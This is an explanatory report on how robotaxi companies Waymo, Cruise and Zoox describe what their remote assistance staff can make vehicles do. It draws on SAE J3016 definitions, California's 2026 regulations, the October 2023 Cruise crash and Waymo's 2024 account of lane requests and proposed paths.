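# How Waymo, Cruise and Zoox describe the powers of their remote assistance staff

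## Remote assistance, remote driving and why the wording matters

A robotaxi carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Its onboard hardware and software, together called the automated driving system (ADS), steer, brake and monitor the road. Robotaxi companies also employ remote assistants in distant operations centres. A vehicle can contact them when its software cannot resolve a situation, such as a street full of roadworks or an object in the lane that may or may not be solid. Their work is called remote assistance.

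Waymo, owned by Alphabet, and Zoox, owned by Amazon, run robotaxi services today. Cruise belonged to General Motors, which stopped funding its robotaxi service in December 2024. The three American companies have generally presented their remote staff publicly as advisers to a vehicle that drives itself. How accurate that description is depends on what the staff can make a vehicle do and whether its software can reject their instructions.

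### What happens when a vehicle requests help

Suppose construction equipment blocks a lane, and a road crew has sprayed temporary lines that lead onto the shoulder. The ADS detects the lines, but the road rules do not normally permit driving on the shoulder, so it requests assistance. The vehicle sends data from its cameras and other sensors to an operations centre, where a remote assistant reviews the data and replies that the vehicle may proceed. The ADS then follows the lines around the equipment, doing all the steering and braking itself. Darcyne Foldenauer, director of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, gave this example in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*.

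Remote assistance takes time, and sometimes nobody answers. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked companies in the industry about their remote staff. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote that Aurora's driverless trucks would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if they received no answer. May Mobility, a driverless shuttle company whose letter accompanies Aurora's, put the latency between its vehicles and its Michigan centre at 100 to 140 milliseconds. That covers only the message's travel time, and a person who has just been shown an unfamiliar junction needs far longer to make sense of it.

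If the trip cannot go on, the ADS brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The term comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard known as J3016. Robotaxis are Level 4 on its scale of automation, which means the ADS must be able to reach this state without human help. J3016 allows the vehicle either to leave the traffic lanes or to stop in its current path, so a taxi waiting for an answer may be at the kerb or blocking a street. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) records that the department received reports in 2021 and 2022 of driverless vehicles stopped in the roadway. Contact with a remote assistant resolved many of these stops, but in other cases the company had to send someone to fetch the vehicle.

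The vehicle does not necessarily have to follow the reply. May Mobility wrote that its ADS must validate every suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it. According to Interiano, an Aurora truck acts on a suggestion "only if and when it can find a way to do so safely". These are the companies' own descriptions of their designs. Markey also asked how often remote sessions occur and what share of them change the vehicle's driving plan, but neither company gave a figure.

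### Where the engineering standard draws the line

J3016 is based on the dynamic driving task, meaning everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. SAE International lists six parts: steering; accelerating and braking; watching the road and recognising what is on it; responding to what appears; planning manoeuvres; and making the vehicle conspicuous with lights, horn and signals. The task excludes the "strategic" functions of choosing a destination, picking waypoints and scheduling the trip.

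Section 3.23 defines remote assistance as information or advice that a distant person gives a driverless vehicle, in response to an event, so that it can continue a trip when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage. The ADS performs the complete driving task throughout. In the definition's first example, a vehicle reports that it cannot get around an unannounced construction area, and the person provides a new pathway for it to follow. In the second, a vehicle stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. The assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed.

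Section 3.24 defines remote driving as performing part or all of the driving task in real time without being at the vehicle's own controls. Someone who only brakes the vehicle remotely is therefore still driving it. A remote driver also has the authority to overrule the ADS on steering and speed. Many people call remote driving "teleoperation", but SAE International avoids that term because writers use it inconsistently.

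Under J3016, a person can be a remote driver without using a steering wheel or pedals. One example is someone who stands beside a car and holds down a button on the key fob while the car parks itself, watching for anything in the way. If a dog runs into the car's path, the person lets go of the button and the car stops. This person counts as a remote driver because the watching is part of the driving task. A police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that traffic should ignore a stop sign does not count, even if a driverless car acts on the announcement, because the officer has only created a condition for the ADS to take into account.

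This boundary between remote assistance and remote driving depends on who watches for hazards from moment to moment and who makes the final decision about the vehicle's motion. The classification therefore depends partly on whether the onboard software can reject a path that a remote worker proposes. If it can, the worker has no authority to overrule it.

Planning manoeuvres is part of the driving task, but a person who supplies a pathway around roadworks seems to have planned a manoeuvre. The definitions are consistent only if the pathway is an input that the ADS checks against what it senses and turns into motion. J3016 does not specify how much planning the software must still do for this to be true. Other bodies have not agreed on what kind of help this is. TRB's *Regulatory Assessment for Remote Assistance and Remote Driving*, the outline of a research project at the US Transportation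 Research Board, describes the remote person as giving "strategic advice". A proposal for United Nations guidance, listed as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, concerns support for "tactical functions", the class that includes manoeuvre planning.

Use of J3016 is voluntary, and it defines roles by how a system is designed, regardless of what happens in practice. A driver who neglects the road while cruise control is on is still the driver, and by the same reasoning an assistant who gives a disastrous instruction is still an assistant. The label a company's staff receive therefore depends mostly on how the company describes its own design.

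### What the 2023 best practice added

The distinction was still fairly new when the companies began to describe their remote assistance. SAE Update (2021) lists remote assistance and remote driving among the terms added to J3016 in that year's edition. Confusion persisted, and in November 2023 the AVSC, which operates under SAE's industry arm, responded with a 25-page guide, SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023). The guide keeps the J3016 definition and builds a procedure around it, from collecting vehicle data, through the triggers for a request, to the assistant's response. It also offers suggestions for training and lists data that an assistant might need. Customer support, dispatching and general fleet monitoring are separate jobs, even where one employee does several of them.

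Its most consequential claim is that remote assistance is not safety-critical. Assistants have no duty to notice a danger and intervene, and the vehicle remains fully responsible for driving safely. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies automated vehicle safety, explained the implication to AutoVision News. He said that frequent calls for help might make a fleet expensive to run but are not in themselves a safety problem, and that the danger is a vehicle that should call for help and does not.

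That covers a missing call but not a wrong answer. If the "empty bag" is actually a block of concrete, the vehicle had stopped correctly and a human has told it to go. Whether the vehicle then avoids a collision depends on what the ADS still checks after accepting the answer. The claim that assistance is never safety-critical therefore depends on the ADS's ability to refuse unsafe instructions. The best practice is guidance written by industry for industry, and it does not provide for inspections. According to Interiano, Aurora "led the charge" in creating the best practice's definitions.

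### A scale of powers

Two categories are too few for comparing operations, because a company can describe very different tools as assistance. The scale below runs roughly from the least to the most direct influence on a vehicle's movement. The right-hand column shows how each power fits SAE International's definitions.

| Power | What the remote person does | Position under J3016 |
|---|---|---|
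| Answer a factual question | Identifies an object as an empty bag | Assistance |
| Confirm a manoeuvre | Agrees that the vehicle may use the shoulder | Assistance |
| Close or choose a lane | Marks a lane as blocked, or indicates which one to take | Assistance, if the ADS plans and carries out the lane change |
| Draw a path | Proposes a line around roadworks | Assistance, if the ADS keeps the driving task |
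| Change the route | Sends the vehicle along other streets or to another destination | Revised goals can be assistance; choosing a destination is dispatching |
| Order a stop or pull-over | Tells the vehicle to halt or to park | Unclear, especially if the person acts unprompted |
| Move a stopped vehicle | Gets a stranded vehicle out of the way | Assistance if the ADS controls the motion and watches for hazards; otherwise driving |
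| Drive remotely | Steers, brakes or accelerates in real time | Remote driving |

The powers are not listed in order of danger, since a mistaken answer about an object ahead can do more harm than a badly drawn path that the vehicle follows at walking pace. For any of these powers, it also matters whether the vehicle or the person starts the exchange. The vehicle sends a confirmation request after narrowing the choice to yes or no, whereas a person who intervenes unasked must already have been watching.

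An order to stop is hard to classify as remote assistance or remote driving. Slowing a vehicle is part of the driving task, so someone who stops a car to avoid a collision is plainly doing what a driver does. The British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles agrees, excluding any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance (BSI, 2023). A non-urgent instruction to pull over at the next safe place looks more like a revised goal. California requires remote assistants to have the power to stop a vehicle.

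### What follows from the label in California

California's first rules for driverless vehicles, in 2018, covered only one kind of remote worker. A company had to certify, among other things, that there was "a communication link between the vehicle and a remote operator", in the words of CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). The state replaced those rules on 28 April 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes the change as the most significant update to the rules since driverless testing began. The new rules replaced "remote operator" with "remote driver" and "remote assistant", terms that California DMV took from J3016 and considered more accurate.

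The section numbers also changed, so an old citation can now point to the wrong rule. Section 227.38 used to govern permits for driverless testing, as the older list in Justia's *California Code of Regulations* shows, so a reference to section 227.38(f) in a document from before the change concerns that earlier text. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.7, on testing, now covers remote drivers in section 227.38 and remote assistants in section 227.40. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.8 applies the same requirements to vehicles in commercial deployment.

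An assistant must hold a valid driving licence and complete training and assessment for each type of request the company assigns. A remote driver needs much more:

- an individual permit from the department;
- a licence held for the preceding three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured or killed anyone;
- ten years without a conviction for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs, or a licence suspension for it.

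The company must also tell the department which remote driving tasks it may assign and how it will limit fatigue. The California DMV's reason was that a remote driver is "akin to a test driver", the person who sits behind the wheel of an experimental vehicle ready to take over.

In April 2025 the department proposed requiring individual permits for remote assistants as well as remote drivers, and San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, supported the idea. The adopted rules require permits only for remote drivers.

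Assistants nonetheless hold real power over the vehicle. The California DMV requires that they be able to bring it to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there, with no functions running in autonomous mode. They must also be able to carry out instructions from police and firefighters, which can include getting the vehicle to move. Under the 2025 proposal, an assistant could "provide a command" to reach a minimal risk condition, but in the final definition the assistant "alerts" the ADS to the need for one. "Alerts" fits an advisory role better, but the required ability to stop the vehicle still reads like a power to command, since the requirement does not provide for the ADS to refuse.

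The label also affects what the public learns. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists "vehicle immobilizations" among the new safety data that companies must report. An immobilization is a stop in an active traffic lane from which the vehicle cannot continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. If a remote assistant helps the vehicle continue without driving it, the stop does not meet the definition. A company that classed the same person as a remote driver would have to report the stop.

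Responsibility for traffic offences may shift in a similar way. Under the California definitions, a vehicle is in autonomous mode while the ADS performs the driving task. A police officer who sees a vehicle in that mode break a traffic law issues a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. Once a remote person performs the task, ordinary traffic law might apply to that person as the human driver. SAE International warns that words such as "driver" and "operate" can have legal meanings that differ from its technical ones, so a company cannot settle a question of liability by citing J3016.

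### Where the companies stood in 2018

In 2018, before these definitions existed, Axios' *Autonomous vehicles still need help from distant humans* listed Cruise and Zoox, along with Toyota and Nissan, among the companies that planned to use teleoperation "to some degree". A Waymo car that was unsure what to do could instead contact a human for advice or default to a safe action. The article's clearest example of teleoperation was a trucking company, Starsky Robotics, whose drivers sat in an office with screens, a steering wheel and pedals and drove trucks remotely from distribution centres to the highway. Critics worried that a delay on an ordinary cellular network could keep such a driver from reacting in time. The article does not establish that Cruise or Zoox intended to steer taxis this way, since "teleoperation" then covered almost anything a distant person might do to a vehicle. Axios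 amended the article to clarify how Waymo's cars interacted with people.

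## Cruise in 2023: quick confirmations and guidance through difficult streets

Cruise began carrying passengers in driverless cars in San Francisco in September 2021 and began charging for rides in June 2022. It openly employed remote assistants. In 2022, someone asked its founder and chief executive, Kyle Vogt, whether he could foresee removing remote human oversight from the fleet. He answered "Why?", according to Popular Science's *CEO of self-driving car company admits that humans may always be part*. Vogt evidently regarded the assistants as a lasting part of the business, but his answer didn't specify what they could make a car do.

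Cruise's dealings with regulators in this period were mostly about expanding its service. In December 2022, Cruise (2022) asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides, to let it extend its driverless service to all hours and to speeds of up to 35 mph, with 100 cars at first. It cited nearly five million miles of driving, more than 600,000 of them driverless.

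A month earlier, the company had published a safety report with a five-step scale of "degraded states" that describes what a car does when its equipment fails. At the mildest step, the car finishes its shift. At the third it pulls over, and at the fifth it brakes to a stop in its lane. A field support team then collects it. The scale does not mention remote assistants. This omission is limited evidence about their role, because the scale covers equipment failures rather than confusing streets, but it gives the impression that the car operates without human help until a crew arrives.

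In November 2023, the AI critic Marcus complained in *Could Cruise be the Theranos of AI?* of "almost zero public disclosure" about how any driverless car company used its remote operators. By then Cruise, under pressure, had begun to explain how it used them.

### The newspaper's figure and Vogt's reply

On 2 October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian. Three weeks later the California DMV suspended the company's driverless permits, and Cruise then paused its driverless cars everywhere. On 3 November The New York Times' *G.M.'s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless Race. It Got Ugly* (2023) reported, citing two people familiar with the company's operations, that workers intervened to assist the cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. The article added that staff frequently had to "do something to remotely control a car" after the car signalled that it was having trouble.

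The article did not specify what the "something" was, and "control" could mean anything from answering a question to steering. By the end of December, Michigan Public (2023) had dropped the word "something" and was reporting that remote workers had to intervene "to control" the vehicles every 2.5 to five miles.

Vogt replied on 5 November on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The thread's title alleged that Cruise relied on human operators "to achieve 'autonomous' driving", according to Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*, which reposts a CNBC report by Lora Kolodny. Vogt wrote that the cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time on average in complex urban environments. In a passage quoted in Teslarati's *Cruise CEO explains robotaxi fleet's human remote assistance system*, he said this was low enough that reducing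 it much further would save little money, and that having people review certain situations was useful.

Vogt also disputed the newspaper's interpretation of the 2.5-to-5-mile figure. He said it measured how often cars opened a request for help, often before it was certain that they needed any. According to Vogt, many requests resolved themselves before a person looked at them, and many others only needed someone to confirm that the car could proceed, which took seconds. In the sessions that took longer, a person guided the car through a difficult situation.

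Asking early makes practical sense. If a delivery van has stopped in the lane ahead and the car asks for help while still some way off, an assistant can be looking at the scene by the time the car arrives. If the van drives away first, nobody has to answer the request. A company that designs its cars to ask early will record more requests than one whose cars wait until they are stuck, even if the two fleets need the same amount of human help.

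The reply is weaker as an account of powers. A quick confirmation can still be dangerous if it is wrong, and "guiding" is vague. It could mean closing a lane, drawing a path or giving a series of instructions as the car creeps forward. Vogt did not specify which, or who watched for hazards in the meantime. Those details would help establish whether the person was assisting or driving.

### "Wayfinding intel"

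Cruise spokesperson Tiffany Testo answered CNBC's request for more information by email, and Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* reproduces much of her reply. A remote assistance session typically occurred every four to five miles. Testo said this was typically because something such as roadworks or a detour obstructed the car's intended path, or because the car needed help identifying an object. Sessions took up 2–4% of a car's time on the road, and the assistant was "providing wayfinding intel to the AV, not controlling it remotely". Cruise typically had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

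Testo also described how Cruise prepared its assistants. They passed background and driving record checks, then completed two weeks of training made up of classroom lessons, practice scenarios, shadowing of live work and tests. They received further training whenever Cruise introduced a new feature.

"Wayfinding intel" presents the job as clearly advisory, like reading a map for a driver. The phrase fits the roadworks example well but the other one badly, because a person who tells a car that the thing in front of it is harmless is making a judgement about safety. Testo clearly denied remote control, but the denial ruled out only remote driving. Suggesting a path, closing a lane and ordering a car to stop can all fall short of remote driving, and Testo's published answers do not distinguish between them.

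Gizmodo also asked Cruise what kinds of control an assistant had over the car. Marcus accepted that Cruise might just be "super fussy" and that most interventions might be minor, but argued that nobody could judge without knowing what the remote operators were doing and why.

### How busy was an assistant?

The figures Cruise released allow a rough estimate of workload. If an assistant covers 15 cars and each is in a session 2% of the time, an average of 15 × 0.02 = 0.3 sessions are open at any moment. With 20 cars at 4%, the average is 20 × 0.04 = 0.8. An assistant who handles one session at a time would therefore be busy for roughly 30% to 80% of a shift.

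Cruise did not give an average speed, but 12 mph, including stops, is plausible for a city taxi. At that speed, a car covers four to five miles in 20 to 25 minutes. A typical session would take up 2–4% of that time, or 24 to 60 seconds, and each assistant would have 36 to 60 sessions an hour.

This is consistent with Vogt's description of many quick answers and a few long sessions, but it provides little information about the long ones. If sessions averaged 40 seconds and nine in ten took only 10 seconds, the remaining tenth would average more than five minutes. Assistants have the most influence over a car's movements in these long sessions, and Cruise published no separate figure for them.

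The newspaper also reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle. Most of them must have been doing jobs other than remote assistance, such as charging, cleaning and retrieving the cars. Keeping one desk occupied around the clock takes about four full-time employees, since a week has 168 hours. At one desk for every 15 to 20 cars, Cruise would have needed to employ roughly 0.2 to 0.3 remote assistants per car. The 1.5 figure is therefore a poor guide to how much remote help the cars received.

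An assistant could already be busy when a car requested help, even though the average load was less than one session. Even if cars run into trouble independently of one another, two or more of an assistant's cars would be in session together about 3.5% of the time at the low end of Cruise's figures and about 19% of the time at the high end. An operations centre can ease this problem by sending each request to whichever assistant is free.

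Pooling helps much less when many cars have the same problem at once, as cars in one city often will. If a burst water main closes a street and holds up ten of an assistant's 20 cars for ten minutes each, those cars need 100 extra minutes of assistance. If all 20 cars spend 16 hours on the road that day, they total 19,200 minutes, so the incident raises the daily average by only about half a percentage point. But during those ten minutes, all ten cars need the same assistant at once, and most of them have to wait, possibly in a traffic lane. A company could therefore truthfully report an average of 2–4% for a day when its cars blocked a street.

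### Requests, sessions and changes of plan

Much of the argument in November 2023 came from treating three different counts as one: the car's requests for help, the sessions in which a person takes part, and the changes to the driving plan. There are fewer sessions than requests because some requests lapse. There are fewer changes than sessions because a person may look at the scene and agree with what the car proposed.

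The counts can differ widely. In an invented example, a fleet makes 100 requests over 450 miles. Forty lapse before anyone looks, and remote assistants answer the other 60. They approve the car's own plan in 50 cases and give it a new path in ten. The fleet has therefore made a request every 4.5 miles, received a human answer every 7.5 miles and changed its plan on human advice every 45 miles.

Cruise's language blurred these distinctions. Vogt treated the newspaper's figure as a count of requests. Testo's figure of four to five miles falls within the same range but refers to "sessions". If a session began when the car opened it, her figure includes cases in which no person did anything. If it began when an assistant joined, people were involved nearly as often as the newspaper had reported. Cruise gave no figure for changes to the driving plan, the number Senator Markey would ask the industry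 for in 2026.

Even that number would understate how much the cars relied on people. A car that waits for permission and then carries out its original plan might have stayed where it was without the answer. A fuller account would also count the times a car could not have continued alone.

### The remote assistants in the October 2023 crash

The most detailed public evidence about Cruise's remote staff comes from the crash that led to the suspension. At about 9:29 pm on 2 October, a human-driven Nissan struck a woman who was crossing Fifth Street at Market Street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car with no passengers. The Cruise car hit her, stopped briefly and then drove about 20 feet with her underneath.

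Cruise and General Motors (GM) hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and in January 2024 Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the CPUC, together with a redacted technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. The lawyers examined what Cruise had told regulators and expressly left the safety of its operations to others, so their report mentions remote staff only in passing. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out as a further limit that the firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

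Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two documents into a single sequence. The main events after the car hit the woman were these:

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 18.6 mph and its software registers a side collision |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants have live video and sound from the car |
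| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch in wheel speeds and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The assistants were hourly workers in Scottsdale, Arizona, who monitored the fleet around the clock from cubicles with three screens each, according to Fortune (2024). They had no part in the car's decision to move. It set off one-twentieth of a second after halting, far too soon for anyone to have approved the manoeuvre. The software had lost accurate track of the woman and wrongly placed her beside the car, so it responded as it would to a side collision, by pulling over, instead of making the emergency stop required after a frontal one. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error it did not treat the spot as a place to stop.

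What the assistants saw is less certain. Cruise interviewed members of the team on 10 and 12 October. According to the interviewer's notes, one operator saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" of the car and added that "you could see and hear the bumps". Another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel learned of these two people only after Cruise had announced mass layoffs in December. One declined an interview and the other did not reply. Koopman concludes that the remote team seemed to know of the dragging almost at once. The notes support only the narrower conclusion that at least one operator knew the car had hit a person and at least one knew it was moving. They do not show that anyone understood the woman was underneath.

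The car had also sent the centre a three-second clip within seconds of the impact. Koopman writes that it showed only the collision. The blogger Luu, in notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, writes that it covered the three seconds immediately after the collision, which would include the first second or so of the pullover. At 3:45 the next morning Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, worked out from the remote assistance centre's data that the car had driven on by one or two car lengths, so the centre's records had contained evidence of the movement from the start.

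Cruise employees gave inconsistent accounts of the assistants' role. During a meeting that morning, the chief operating officer, Gil West, wrote to colleagues that the car had moved "before RA [remote assistance] connection". On 16 October the DMV asked whether remote assistance was connected when the car moved forward, and Cruise answered yes. Cruise also confirmed that the car had decided on its own to move, and said the assistant gave input only after the final stop. If the assistants connected during the pullover but gave no input until it was over, Cruise's answers to the DMV are consistent with one another and with the operators' recollections, but not with West's message.

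There was also confusion about who had misjudged the collision. While preparing to brief the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, Wood proposed to explain that remote assistance had characterised the crash as a minor collision, for which the car was designed to pull over. The timing makes it very unlikely that this explains the first movement. Exponent attributes the error to the car's software, as does the recall notice that Cruise filed in November. NHTSA summarised the fault as one in a "Collision Detection Subsystem" that could make a car pull over when it should have remained stationary.

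A remote assistant's command to stop the car would probably have made little difference that night. Exponent cites research in which drivers took two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. At that pace, an assistant who connected five seconds after the impact would have reacted at seven or eight seconds, when the car was already slowing. But the car stopped early only because the woman's body was interfering with a wheel. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet, looking for a place to pull over. At its top speed of 7.7 mph, the remaining 80 feet would have taken about seven seconds, long enough for a stop command to matter. These accounts do not mention anyone in Scottsdale trying to send one.

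Koopman argues that the car should have needed at least an override from the remote centre before it moved again. Cruise said its cars routinely requested confirmation when roadworks blocked their path. After hitting a person, this car contacted the centre but began the pullover without waiting for a response. Staff connected within seconds and could see and hear the scene, but the design gave them no control over the pullover.

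The remote assistants became more active once the car was stationary. At 9:37 pm an assistant began speaking through the car to the emergency crews. In a partial transcript, the crews tell the assistant several times to disable the vehicle, power it down and make sure it would not move. The DMV later asked for video up to the point at which "Law Enforcement instructs the Remote Assistant to disable the autonomous technology". Police, firefighters and the DMV clearly believed that the assistant could immobilise the car. The published report does not explain how an assistant would do this, or whether the same person could have set the car moving again.

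An NHTSA official raised a related question at the agency's briefing on 3 October, asking whether remote assistance could detect that a pedestrian was trapped. Wood said that it could, and that the car's sensors could too. The claim about the sensors was overstated. According to Exponent, the software briefly detected the woman's legs but neither classified nor tracked them after the impact. The claim about remote assistance may well have been right, since a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the view would help only if someone recognised what it showed and could act on it. Cruise did not interview its remote staff about the crash for more than a week, and Quinn Emanuel recommended that it consult them promptly in future.

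### Could a Cruise car refuse guidance?

In the 2023 statements discussed here, including Vogt's comment and the answers Testo sent to CNBC, Cruise never claimed that a car could refuse an assistant's guidance. The Quinn Emanuel report's discussion of remote staff does not mention such an ability either.

These sources do not show whether a Cruise car would have checked a suggested path against its own sensors and declined to follow it if the path was unsafe. Even if assistants only supplied information and the software decided how to use it, a car with no better evidence of its own may simply have acted on the answer it received. Vogt's point that many requests resolved themselves does not settle the question, because those cars withdrew their requests before anyone answered and so had no guidance to reject. The crash provides no evidence either, since the assistants offered no guidance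 while the car was moving.

### After November 2023

Vogt had left the company by mid-November. In response to the crash, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to update their software. It told NHTSA that with the update, the car would have stayed where it was on 2 October. The update corrected the car's own decision and did not add the kind of human approval Koopman recommended.

In January 2024, Cruise tried to settle the complaint that it had withheld information. It offered the CPUC $75,000 and better data on collisions and on stops in a minimal risk condition. As the Quinn Emanuel report describes it, the offer did not include data on the number or content of remote sessions. When Cruise published the report that month, it attributed the dragging to the car mistaking a frontal collision for a side impact.

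The executives who took over told reporters they were in no rush to return to the road, according to The Star's *The very slow restart of GM's Cruise driverless car business* (2024). Cruise does not appear to have revised its description of remote assistance before General Motors withdrew its funding in December 2024, so Vogt and Testo's comments in November 2023 remain its fullest public account of what the staff could do.

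## Waymo's 2024 explanation: questions, lane choices and proposed paths

In May 2024, six months after Cruise answered questions about its remote staff, Waymo published *Fleet response*, a blog post on what a remote assistant can see and how the assistant can influence a car's path. Cruise had spoken only of "guiding" a car, but Waymo named several kinds of guidance and illustrated the post with two videos. Waymo's cars were then driving tens of thousands of miles a day without a human driver in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin.

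### Earlier descriptions, from 2018 to January 2024

In April 2018 Waymo applied to the California DMV to test a fleet of 52 cars with nobody in the driver's seat. California's rules at the time used the term "remote operator", which could include someone who drove the car from a distance. Waymo wrote in a footnote to its *Application Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Tester Program* (2018) that it had no remote-driving function and did not intend to have one, citing safety and the fact that its cars already performed the whole driving task.

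The same application described "Fleet Response Specialists" who monitored the status of every car in real time, and a separate Rider Support team that talked to passengers. The DMV's form required applicants to explain how they would monitor their vehicles, which may account for the wording. Monitoring a car's status could mean following its position and any faults on a screen rather than watching the road for hazards. By 2026 Waymo was denying that its assistants continuously monitored any vehicle.

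The specialists trained for three weeks, a week longer than Cruise's assistants did in 2023. They attended classes, watched experienced colleagues, handled real requests under supervision and learned to tell genuine collision alerts from false ones. The training outline mentions a tool for communicating with the cars but does not list the messages specialists could send.

Waymo's descriptions in 2020 were brief. The cybersecurity pages of its September safety report said that cars could request information about road conditions from the operations team but remained responsible for the driving task at all times (Waymo, 2020). *Sharing our safety framework* (2020), a blog post Waymo published the following month, added that staff could confirm what the automated driving system (ADS) was detecting. Both passages present the assistant as a source of facts. Waymo also acknowledged that year that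 an assistant might direct a car to pull over and stop, for instance because of a road closure far ahead.

Waymo filed *Advice Letter 0002* (2024) with the CPUC four months before the blog post. The letter includes a passenger safety plan. After a possible collision or an interrupted trip, assistants would review the camera feeds and help the ADS resolve the problem, often within seconds. If that took longer, they could play messages through the car's external speakers, such as a request for another driver to back up. They could also speak to police and firefighters through the speakers inside the car, and authorise a switch to manual mode so that someone at the scene could drive the car.

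A footnote adds that the Remote Assistance team "does not operate our AVs remotely" and instead provides information for the car to use. Authorising manual mode goes beyond providing information because it lets a person at the scene take over driving from the ADS, though the authorisation itself is not driving.

### What the assistant can see

According to the May 2024 post, an assistant can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, view a three-dimensional graphic of what the car perceives around it, and rewind the available feeds. Comparing the video with the graphic could show that the software has made a mistake, such as treating a parked lorry as one waiting in traffic. Rewinding helps the assistant answer questions such as how long the lorry has been standing there.

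An object that the software has failed to detect will not appear in the graphic, so the assistant has to notice it on camera. In October 2023, the software in a Cruise car lost track of a woman under the car, although she was visible to one of its cameras. Rewinding can also be a problem, because the street keeps changing while the assistant watches what happened ten seconds ago.

Waymo says it handles delay by having the ADS keep taking in information and making decisions while it waits for a reply and after it receives one. The obstruction may clear before the reply arrives. Waymo wrote that the cars resolve "the vast majority" of such situations without assistance, a claim similar to Vogt's about Cruise. Neither company published the counts, so it is hard to tell from the proportion how much the cars depend on people. If nine in ten requests no longer needed an answer, a fleet that made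 5,000 requests a day would still need 500 human answers, while one that made 500 would need 50.

### From answering a question to proposing a path

Waymo likened the arrangement to "phone-a-friend", the television quiz option that lets a contestant call someone for help. In the post's simplest example, a car approaches roadworks with cones in an unusual pattern and sends the assistant a question about which lane they close. The assistant looks at the scene and answers, and the ADS determines how to proceed.

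In more ambiguous situations, an assistant can influence the car's path in three other ways. One is to mark a lane as closed, which Waymo described as indirect influence. The assistant can also influence the path explicitly by requesting a particular lane or, in what Waymo described as the most complex cases only, by proposing a path for the car to consider. The right-hand column below is an inference from Waymo's statement that the ADS remains in control throughout.

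| Type of input | What the assistant specifies | What the ADS still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to a question | A fact, such as which lane the cones close | What the fact means for its route |
| Lane closure | A lane that the car should not use | Which of the remaining lanes to take |
| Lane request | The lane that the car should use | Whether and when to move into it, and at what speed |
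| Proposed path | A line over the next stretch of road | Whether and when to follow it, with all steering and braking |

Waymo's 2020 safety report divides its driving software into three main parts, which help to explain the difference between these inputs. Perception identifies what is on the road, including whether cones block a lane. Behaviour prediction estimates what other road users will do, and the planner uses both to plot a path. An answer about cones supplies a fact that perception could not establish, and the planner can then work as usual. A proposed path is a provisional version of what the planner itself produces. Waymo has not published how these inputs enter the software, so the match is approximate. Still, the quiz-show comparison with phoning a friend does not fit proposed paths, because an assistant who draws one has already decided where the car should go, subject to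 the software's approval.

J3016 still allows that to count as remote assistance. Koopman rejected that description as too modest in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, written the day after a Senate hearing in February 2026. He argued that Waymo had "remote human drivers in a very real sense", although they were not "full teleoperators". J3016 has no such intermediate category.

An input that leaves more to the software can still change where the car goes. If an assistant replies that the cones close the right-hand lane, a car in that lane has to leave it, just as it would after a request to use the left-hand lane.

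### The emergency vehicle

One of the post's two videos illustrates an assistant's screen while a car deals with an active emergency vehicle. According to Waymo's caption and its general account of the process, the car contacts an assistant, who views the scene through the tools described above and gives the ADS "additional context". The ADS uses this alongside its own information to drive on. Waymo cited the video as an example of a request from the ADS in a February 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026).

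Waymo's caption and letter do not include the car's question or the assistant's reply. The assistant might have confirmed that the emergency vehicle was stationary, marked its lane as blocked or asked the car to use another lane. These are different powers, so the example shows more about what the assistant could see than about how much the assistant could influence the car.

### The blocked street and the private driveway

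Waymo described the other video in more detail, though in two places. The 2024 caption mentions a blocked, narrow street, a truck that needs room and a private driveway. The 2026 letter adds a cyclist and the car's later movements. Together they give this sequence:

1. The car is on the blocked street, and clearing it means making way for the truck.
2. The assistant suggests a path that makes use of a private driveway, which a Waymo car does not normally enter.
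3. The ADS detects a cyclist who will shortly be in the proposed path, and it delays.
4. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to create space.
5. The assistant proposes that the car rejoin the road, and it does so.

The car probably reversed into the driveway, although neither account states this outright.

The cyclist is the most useful detail for classifying the assistant's role, because the ADS detected the cyclist and waited after a person had proposed the path. But Waymo chose the example, and the caption does not mention the cyclist. Waymo explained the delay in writing 21 months later, when it was defending its remote assistance to a senator.

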